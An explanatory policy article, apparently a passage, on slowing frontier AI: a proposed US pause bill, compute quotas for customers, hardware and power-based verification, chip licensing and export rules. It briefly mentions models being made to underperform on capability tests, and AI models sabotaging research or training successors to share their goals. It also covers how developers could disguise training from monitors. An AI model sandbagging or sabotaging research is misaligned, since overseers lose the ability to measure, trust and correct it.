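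Synthetic data presents a different problem, because the number of operations needed to generate it may be a poor measure of its value. If a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token writes a trillion tokens of training text, it performs about 2×10²³ operations, or 2% of the threshold. But a model trained on this text may pick up abilities that originally took 5×10²⁶ operations to create. The EU counts the operations used to generate synthetic data, which would add only 2% of the threshold in this case. Also counting the training of the model that wrote the text would close the loophole, but it could put a small model over the threshold because its training data included some ChatGPT answers.

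A law also has to specify which runs to include. A draft bill by the Center for AI Policy, which thezvi discusses in *RTFB*, counted only the "final training run", leaving out the experiments behind a model. Counting every experiment would be more complete, but one experiment may contribute to several models, and it isn't obvious how to divide its compute among them.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

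Suppose a university downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes it on ten million tokens of medical text. That takes about 2.4×10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could perform in 14 hours if the model fit in its memory. The university adds very little computation, but the original model is above the threshold. Read literally, a ban on fine-tuning advanced systems would make the project illegal, and the bill's criminal penalties also apply to people outside AI companies. A prosecutor would still have to prove recklessness, and in practice nobody could find most such projects.

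Under the European Commission's more lenient rule of thumb, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this Llama model, a third would be about 1.3×10²⁵ operations, so the university would be well below the limit. This rule would be too lenient for a pause, because the owner of a model above the pause's threshold could keep improving it in steps that each stayed under a third.

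A ban on modifying models would also prevent safety repairs that require retraining. If a company discovered that users could trick its chatbot into helping with a cyberattack, it could add a filter outside the model but couldn't retrain the model to refuse. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the department may not be operating yet during the pause. An exception for repairs would be sensible, although companies could use it to disguise other improvements.

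### Splitting a run

The simplest way to evade the threshold would be to train a model to 9×10²⁴ operations, rename it and continue training. A cumulative count would prevent this. California's law, for example, counts the original run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. The count should stay with the model when it is sold, because otherwise one company could train a model to just below the threshold and sell it to a second company, which would start again from zero.

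A developer could also train several models separately and combine them. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li and colleagues copied a partly trained language model, trained each copy on a different subject, and then averaged the copies or combined their predictions. Ten copies at 9×10²⁴ operations each would use 9×10²⁵ in total. A good definition would count that total once the developer combined the copies. Separate models that pass work to one another are harder to classify, since they may act as one product without becoming one model.

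The government couldn't detect most training above the threshold from outside. A large site can reach the threshold in a few days, and it also draws a lot of power when serving customers, so its power use wouldn't reliably reveal a training run. Inspectors would need logs showing which jobs ran on which chips, and employees willing to report falsified logs. Such employees probably exist, given how many signed the July letter on pacing. The bill would be much easier to enforce against a large American company than against a small group renting chips abroad.

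### When the pause would end

The length of the pause depends on how quickly the government can create a department. The Department of Homeland Security took in most of its agencies in March 2003, about three months after the president signed the law creating it, but those agencies already had staff and rules. The AI department would have to hire scarce experts and write new rules, and major federal rules often take more than a year. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition, because most government departments always have some vacancies.

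The president, who nominates department heads for Senate confirmation, would have a lot of influence over the length of the pause. A president who wanted a long pause could delay the nomination, while one who opposed the bill could push through weak rules to end the pause early. The bill would also let companies keep building data centers during the pause. If capacity at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it would roughly quadruple in 14 months and be ready for use when the pause ended.

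### Supporters and opponents

Casar argues that other industries don't get to rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. Sanders's office points out that AI companies promised to stop if their technology became too hard to control, and says they haven't acted on those promises. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the bill, one of whom considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

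The most common objection is that China would not pause. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei could pass 10²⁵ operations in less than two days and match Grok 4's training run in about three months, if all its chips could work on one job. A short American pause might use up only part of the US lead, but a pause of several years could easily erase it. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its domestic pause wouldn't depend on either succeeding.

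Others object to the bill's methods. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agrees that Congress should act quickly but told TRT Haber that the bill neglects alternatives such as independent organizations that check companies' safety practices. Caleb Max, who heads the business-friendly National Artificial Intelligence Association, calls the bill a de facto ban on AI because some executives could say they have already crossed its threshold. He also thinks the penalties are poorly defined and probably unconstitutional.

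American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The 10²⁵ line is fairly safe from this objection if the law explains how to count. The definition of superintelligence is much less precise. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the September 3 announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains. That's an improvement, because the earlier wording could have covered Astra, which OpenAI's president said on September 3 might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as a human. But developers still wouldn't know which tests determine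 whether a system is covered.

### After the 2026 elections

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if that happened, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original backers, has since called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". Both versions are still in committee and will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could fix the counting rules when they do.

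A new bill would still be unlikely to become law. Some Democrats may not want to vote for 20-year prison sentences, and most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Some people on the right share Sanders's concerns. Hawley is a Republican, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon attended the same conference on AI as Sanders in September. But unless Trump changes his mind, dozens of Republicans would have to vote against him for the pause to become law before 2029.

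## Reserving computing capacity for existing models

A national pause would stop all work on new frontier models. A milder option is to let that work continue on only a small part of each company's chips. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, proposed such a plan in *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter on pacing. Under the plan, companies could keep building data centers, but they would have to use most of their compute to run existing models for customers.

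### Seventy percent for customers

Under the plan, a frontier company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on published safety research. It could use the other 5% as it liked, including to train its next model. These figures are examples, and the government would adjust them after measuring how fast models are improving.

This would be a drastic change for Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, serving paying customers made up at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, and serving free users made up at most another 7%. The company says customers want more compute than it has, so it could probably sell the extra capacity, though perhaps at lower prices.

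A percentage rule also has to define whose compute it covers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Suppose a developer controls 100,000 chips and its cloud partners use another 100,000 to serve its models. If the law counts only the developer's own chips, a 5% limit on research allows 5,000 chips. If it counts all 200,000, the developer can use 10,000 for research, and the partners' chips already meet most of its obligation to serve customers.

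Companies might also make their models do badly on capability tests so that the government doesn't tighten the percentages. *Slowing Frontier AI by Restraining Computing Capacity* suggests that auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps suspiciously.

### Publishing safety research

Much AI research improves both safety and capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and more useful. A regulator would have trouble deciding which experiments count as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would have auditors check mainly whether the company has published the work.

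The company would have to release the results of everything it ran on the safety share. It would also have to release the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It could still use these chips to look for better training methods, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results. It could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

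*Slowing Frontier AI by Restraining Computing Capacity* acknowledges that too much openness could make the research less useful, because the most relevant experiments often need the company's real production code, which it won't want to publish. The paper does not settle on a solution, but suggests starting with a quota of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability research. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them keep more details secret. The quota would rise to 25% only once it seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress.

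A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been $2.2 billion. Safety researchers may not have enough good experiments to use that much compute. Publishing the results also shares them with Chinese companies, so any capability research hidden among the safety work would help those companies too.

### The 100% version

If the customer share is 100%, the rule becomes a pause on all training and experiments, and any chip without a customer has to sit idle. "Slowing Frontier AI by Restraining Computing Capacity" argues that the US government could impose this almost immediately, as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

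An advantage of this rule over the Sanders bill is that nobody would have to count the operations in a training run or argue about a threshold. Inspectors would only have to check that every chip was either serving customers or idle. But the rule would stop safety research that needs the company's chips, and an exception for such research would bring back the problem of telling it from capability research.

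A company that expected the pause could generate a large stock of training data before it began. During the pause, the company could keep making inference more efficient, so that each chip did more work when research resumed. It could also keep adding chips, as it could under the Sanders bill.

### Only older models may do research

Another option in the plan limits which models a company may use to help with AI research, rather than limiting compute. The company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a model finished training in August 2026, the public could use it that autumn, but the company's own researchers couldn't use it to build its successor until May 2027.

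The rule has little effect when progress is slow, but its effect grows as progress speeds up. If the research ability of new models doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 60% of the newest model's ability, but it has only an eighth if ability doubles every three months. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to be a small burden. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

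Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. Writing a new training algorithm clearly does, but fixing a slow database that researchers happen to use is harder to classify. "Slowing Frontier AI by Restraining Computing Capacity" favors exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but only if companies don't abuse them.

In the long run, the authors would prefer to limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even when these were slower. But nobody can measure such a risk with much confidence, and the authors concede that a hostile government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute percentage would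 be much harder to misuse that way.

### What growth does to a percentage

A fixed percentage delays research but doesn't cap it. Suppose a company spends 60% of its compute on research and a new law cuts this to 10%, while its total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Measured against the total on the day the law took effect, its research compute is:

Start: 10%

After one year: 10% × 2.5 = 25%

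After two years: 25% × 2.5 = 62.5%

Within two years the company has as much research compute as before the law.

The 60% matches Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025, based on $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The share is higher in the Tom's Hardware figures for the first half of 2026, at 66% or more, but those figures include internal use that may not be research.

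The 10% comes from the AI Futures Project's assumptions. The project adds the unrestricted 5% to the capability gains it expects from the published safety research, and treats those gains as worth another 5%. The table shows how long a company that starts at 66% would need to get back to its old amount of research compute.

| Growth in total compute | Where the rate comes from | Research cut to 10% | Research cut to 5% |
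|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times a year | AI computing capacity over the past year | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 times a year | OpenAI's compute spending | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 times a year | Anthropic's compute spending | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |

Epoch AI published these figures in November 2026, the 2.6 in *Data Insights* and the spending rates in *The finances of AI*. Compute usually grows faster than spending because chips deliver more computing per dollar over time, so the times in the lower two rows may be a little too long.

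An unrestricted company would also have kept growing during those years, so the rule leaves research compute about two years behind where it would have been. The gap stays the same as long as growth continues at the same rate. To hold research compute constant, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage, in this example from 10% to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

The delay also depends on how much of the safety share companies use for capability research. The authors in effect assume a fifth. If companies used half, the effective research share would be 17.5%, and a company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would need less than a year and a half to recover. The delay would also be shorter if AI agents did most of the research. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute, because inference became more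 efficient. At that rate, the company could run as many research agents as before after about 15 months.

Even 5% of a large company's compute is a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Five percent of that is 85,000, which at the chip speed assumed earlier could perform about 1.3×10²⁷ useful FLOP in a year. That's more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4, though a company that used its whole allowance for one run would have nothing left for the experiments that usually come first.

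The AI Futures Project also tested its proposals in its own forecasting model. The project assumes that the percentages take effect when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. In the model, both the percentages and the nine-month rule slow progress, but the nine-month rule slows it less at first and more once AI is very capable. The project considers this a drawback of the percentages, because most of the time they gain comes early, when the project thinks the risk is lower and the available AI systems are less useful for safety research.

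These results depend heavily on how quickly AI would improve itself, which nobody knows yet. *Slowing Frontier AI by Restraining Computing Capacity* says its authors are very uncertain about this and put the plan together in less than a week. They disagree on when to begin. Some think strict limits would clearly be good today, while others expect them to be neutral or only slightly good, but all support a moderate trial.

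### Customers pay for the next chips

Reserving compute for customers would give AI companies more to sell, and they could spend the added revenue on more chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, and would have been over $40 billion if it had used 70% of its compute to serve paying customers instead of 27%, at the same prices.

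It probably wouldn't have earned that much, because all its competitors would have offered extra capacity at the same time and prices would have fallen. Some customers also pay for Claude because new versions keep getting better, and the rule would have slowed those improvements.

Still, the objection is serious. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. A rule that pushed the company to sell more inference would help it pay those bills. Research would get only a small share of the new chips, but faster growth shortens the delay, as the table shows. Anthropic also doesn't depend entirely on customers for money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion it has raised but not yet spent.

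The AI Futures Project sees the revenue from existing models as an advantage, because companies would lose less and might resist the rule less. That's reasonable if the aim is to gain a year or two. Holding research compute down for longer would require lowering the percentage allowed for research over time or separately limiting the total number of chips.

### Why training looks like inference

The same chips can train new models and serve existing ones, so an inspector can't tell how they will be used later by counting them or by reading a contract that designates them for serving.

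Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because most of its computation can be inference, as in the earlier example of a model that makes ten attempts at a problem and learns from one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could exploit this by showing inspectors 95% of its compute, which would only generate attempts, and using a hidden 5% to learn from them.

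Under the AI Futures plan, a company's own attempts wouldn't count toward the 70%, because no outside customer asked for them. But a friendly firm could pose as a customer, collect and grade millions of answers, and sell them back to the company as training data. The plan would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. It doesn't specify whether a company could hire an outside laboratory to do research with its model and then buy the findings.

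Agents that do AI research are also hard to distinguish from ordinary users. An agent testing a new training method reads files, writes code and runs programs, much like one fixing a bank's accounting software. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether companies use it for customers or for training inside the lab. To tell which, inspectors have to find out who requested the work and what happened to the result.

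### Auditors inside the company

The AI Futures Project would rely mainly on auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee. They could compare customers' bills with the logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and ask engineers about anything that didn't match. AI companies already collect much of this information for billing, and METR has already had employee-level access at Anthropic.

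Auditing is the only test here that can establish a job's purpose. Auditors can read the code that called the model and trace where the answers went. The main weakness is that the company controls the logs. The paper suggests, though, that whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough even without auditors.

That seems plausible for an American company whose employees can quit and talk to the press. It is much less convincing for a secret project run by a government, which could choose the staff, forge the records and punish anyone who talked. An agreement with China would therefore need evidence that neither side could easily fake.

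### Electrical signatures

One candidate method is to classify a chip's work by its power use. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that this would be difficult against a determined government. Several experiments in 2026 have had more encouraging results, but nearly all used single chips or simulations.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program, five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the moment at the end of each step when the computer adjusts the model's parameters.

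The researchers then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others, and it still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. In the fourth, the chip updated only a small set of added parameters and did ordinary inference between updates. Detection fell to 48–88%, but rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during an update.

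Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on permitted work and had it flag everything else. In a day of tests, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But the company being inspected could corrupt the detector during setup. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one disguised run. It still caught undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so inspectors running a simple test would have seen nothing wrong.

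A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but the method still detected 87% of those runs within a day. In a small test with real training, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

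Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center. Other programs can produce the rhythm that the meter detects, and inference for reinforcement learning may not produce it at all. A more basic problem is that the AI Futures plan would allow a site to do some research alongside its work for customers, and that research could set off the alarm. The meter would be much more useful if companies had to keep their serving chips in separate buildings.

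Power draw is an even less reliable measure of how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the company controls. It can do its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, measured this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's settings, the uncertainty would fall to 5.9% in the most favorable case. That is still slightly more than the 5% the AI Futures plan would leave for unrestricted research.

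### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use taps without reading customers' conversations. The tap's equipment turns the data into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors keep the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some records at random, and the company has to produce the originals in a sealed room with no outside connection. If the company had changed any of those records, the inspectors would find out because the hashes would no longer match.

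Taps can be placed on the links between chips or on the cables connecting a cluster to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes the second approach, which needs far fewer taps. Both approaches produce a reliable record, but someone still has to decide whether the recorded work was allowed, and a research agent's request may look just like a customer's.

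Secure network taps aren't ready. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, such as whether light in a fiber-optic cable would need amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. According to *Fides*, a paper on an open-source test version of such a tap, the hardware company Amodo Design reviewed 17 engineering tasks the approach requires and rated only four as active.

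### Slow links and inference-only hardware

Inspectors could also restrict network connections, as they could under the MIRI treaty, but here the restrictions would apply between small groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else.

Suppose each chip writes 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes. The whole group then sends out about half a megabyte a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second would hardly affect customers. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it once at that limit would take 2.3 days, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

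The limit is weaker against reinforcement learning, because the chips mostly send out text. A cheating developer would still have to load each improved version of the model onto the chips, which would take another 2.3 days each time unless it could compress the changes. The limit also doesn't prevent training inside the group. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, or run many small experiments.

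Limiting the hardware itself to inference would go further than a rule on use. Engineers could retrofit existing servers with taps and restricted connections so that the servers ran only approved models, or manufacturers could design chips that are bad at training. This would address the biggest weakness of a rule on use, which is that a company could move its serving chips to research overnight. But the company also couldn't easily move them back to research when the government relaxed the percentages. And an inference-only chip can still run research agents or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so auditors would have to check who was using it.

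### Running the work again

If a company declares that a certain model gave a certain answer, inspectors can run the same model on the same input and check whether the result matches. They need to rerun only a small sample of the jobs. If 1% of the declared jobs are false and inspectors rerun 300 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, however many jobs there are in total. The company has to hand over the hashes before it learns which jobs will be checked, since otherwise it could falsify only the others.

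A rerun shows that the declared work is real, but it doesn't reveal work that the company left out. Inspectors also have to add up the chip-hours the declared jobs needed and check that they account for nearly all the chip-hours available. A company could hide other work by exaggerating how long each declared job took, so inspectors need to time the reruns on similar chips.

Reruns also have to reproduce the original result exactly, and AI software often doesn't. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and the two answers can diverge after a few words. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a post about the MIRI design, argues that engineers have made exact reruns work for one model's inference, but that requiring them for all of a company's software would be slow and expensive, and any update could break them. This objection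 is strong for a treaty that covers every kind of computation. A customer quota is easier to check, because inspectors only need to rerun inference, and a company usually serves most of its customers with a small number of finished models.

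## Licensing chips and large data centers

AI companies have little reason of their own to let inspectors tap their cables or rerun their work, but a licensed company could lose its permission to operate if it refused. Licensing also requires a company to ask before it builds or buys, whereas under a plain cap the government has to discover that someone has built too much. The government can attach conditions to the license, such as requiring guards and customer records, and revoke it if the company breaks them.

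Licensing slows the growth of computing capacity only if the government limits how many chips or sites it approves, or takes a long time to decide. Otherwise, everyone who meets the conditions gets a license, and capacity grows almost as fast as before.

### Microsoft's licensed data centers

In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that highly capable AI models should be licensed and run only in licensed AI data centers. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), wanted data center operators to meet security and safety standards and to know who their customers were. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, Smith wanted a new federal agency to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

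Licensing large data centers would make it easier to enforce decisions about models. If the agency found a model dangerous, it could order a limited number of operators to stop running it. But this wouldn't work for models like DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run elsewhere.

Microsoft's plan, which Congress never adopted, also did not limit the number of licensed data centers, so it would have made AI development more orderly but not necessarily slower.

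### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which combined licenses with numerical ceilings on American AI chips sold abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered who could buy the chips, how many they could buy, where they could install them, and how they had to protect them.

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy as many chips as they wanted. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, got a fixed allocation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would normally approve sales until the allocation ran out and deny them afterward.

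The bureau measured the allocation in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

According to the regulation's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP:

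790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the same figure. Switching to 8-bit numbers makes an H100 about twice as fast but halves the bits in each number, so its TPP stays the same. A faster chip uses up more of the allocation, so unlike a limit in megawatts, the ceiling wouldn't have risen with each new generation of chips.

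Fifty thousand H100s need about 70 megawatts and amount to less than 5% of Colossus 2. But buyers had several legal ways around the country ceiling. The table uses the same chip speed as the earlier calculations.

| Route | Ceiling in H100s | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 19 years |
| Country allocation | 50,000 | 8 months |
| Country allocation with a US agreement | 100,000 | 4 months |
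| Approved national operator, by 2027 | 320,000 per country | 5 weeks |

Small orders needed no license and didn't count toward the country's allocation. An approved national operator's chips didn't count either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A country with three such operators could have had 960,000 H100s on top of its 50,000, which is close to the capacity of Colossus 2. So the rule did more to push large projects toward operators that the US had vetted than to cap how many chips a country could have.

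Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a broader approval. With it, they could put up to 25% of their AI computing power in countries outside the allied group, but no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US. A company with 2 million H100s could therefore put up to 500,000 outside the allied group, with at most 140,000 in a single country such as Brazil.

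Approved operators had to use server rooms without windows and have guards patrol around the clock, unless an alarm system could bring someone within 15 minutes. They had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, and let officials review their records in person. National operators also had to list their customers and explain how they would show that the chips hadn't left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. All approved operators needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the allied countries.

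An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status. That would stop new shipments, but the chips it already had in Riyadh or Jakarta would keep running unless the local government helped shut them down.

The rule would have slowed frontier AI in some countries but not in the United States, where companies could still buy as many chips as they could afford. It is useful as a precedent because a government trying to slow its own companies would need the same administrative tools: a unit of measurement, a public running total, an application process and a list of approved operators.

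### Why the rule was repealed

Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because the Trump administration announced the repeal two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025. The Department of Commerce said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the department had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one.

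The diplomatic complaint is easy to understand, because Switzerland is not an obvious smuggling risk and had the same starting allocation as countries many times its size. The complaint about complexity is also fair, but a simpler rule would have had to drop some of the exceptions that made the ceilings tolerable.

Unlike some other American AI companies, Anthropic wanted to keep the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it urged the administration to strengthen the rule, partly to curb smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips, so it had less to lose from the rule than Nvidia did.

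### Licenses inside the chip

A more ambitious plan would build the license into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to stop large training runs worldwide. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the study of how investigators could trace the world's chips. Another co-author of the pause button paper is from the campaign group PauseAI.

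The most direct mechanism is offline licensing. A chip would work only with a digitally signed permit for a limited amount of computation, which it could check without an internet connection. Suppose a regulator gave each of 1,000 H100s a permit for 10²¹ operations. Together the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the MIRI treaty. After about 23 days of work, they would all stop until the regulator renewed their permits. The regulator could impose a pause by not renewing them.

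Other chips might run only approved models, or exchange data only with a fixed group of other chips. Governments would also keep a global registry of chips, require sellers to check their customers, and limit how many chips factories could make. The production limit would restrict total computing capacity, which the Diffusion Rule was not designed to do.

The paper mentions two possible thresholds, 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. About 100,000 H100s running at peak speed would just reach the first, and at the more realistic speed assumed earlier they would pass the second in a little over two days. Licensing data centers of that size would therefore do little to enforce the limit on training runs unless the chips themselves recorded how many operations they performed.

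Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the technology isn't ready and the political will is lacking. Even if every new chip had such a lock starting tomorrow, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use would not, and they might take years to wear out or become obsolete. The keys that sign the permits would also be extremely valuable, because a thief could use them to unlock any chip and a government could use them to shut down a rival's economy.

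### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company that can legally own them and then send them on to China. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with shipping 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One of the companies, Janford Realtor, had never dealt in real estate, according to prosecutors. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

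A month later, prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a larger case. The smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each. They had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand.

These cases involve far fewer chips than the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that the MIRI treaty estimates have been smuggled into China. Either most smugglers escape prosecution or the estimate is too high, and we can't tell which from court records.

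In the biggest recent case, Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

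Shell companies could have exploited the Diffusion Rule too. Ten of them, each buying 1,700 H100s a year without a license, would have had 51,000 after three years, more than one country's allocation. The rule counted purchases by ultimate owner to prevent this, but someone would still have had to discover that the ten companies shared an owner.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after the US tightened its controls on China. In 2023, the Commerce Department had prohibited exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say clearly whether that covered chips that a Chinese company only rented.

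The Wall Street Journal traced 32 Nvidia racks, with about 2,300 chips, to a data center in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to rent them from an Indonesian telecom company. Renting like this is less risky than smuggling and avoids the trouble of building a data center. It also leaves an American regulator with some influence over the chips, which it doesn't have over smuggled ones.

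### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, a year and a half after abandoning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a license before supplying advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about the capacity of 750 H100s, which would take around ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The new rule sets no ceilings for whole countries.

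The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data center in Malaysia that switches from local customers to Chinese ones needs a license if it passes the threshold. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license or face restrictions on future exports. A seller can't protect itself by not asking who a data center's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data center won't provide this information, the seller is presumed to know about the prohibited use.

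Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The seller must then report the shipments. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, with an exception for certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

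The rule still has gaps. The threshold applies to one data center or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If the company ran one job across all ten, officials could argue that this linked them, but only if they detected it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that websites show people. These run on the same chips as frontier AI, so someone has to check that customers who claim the exemption aren't training chatbots.

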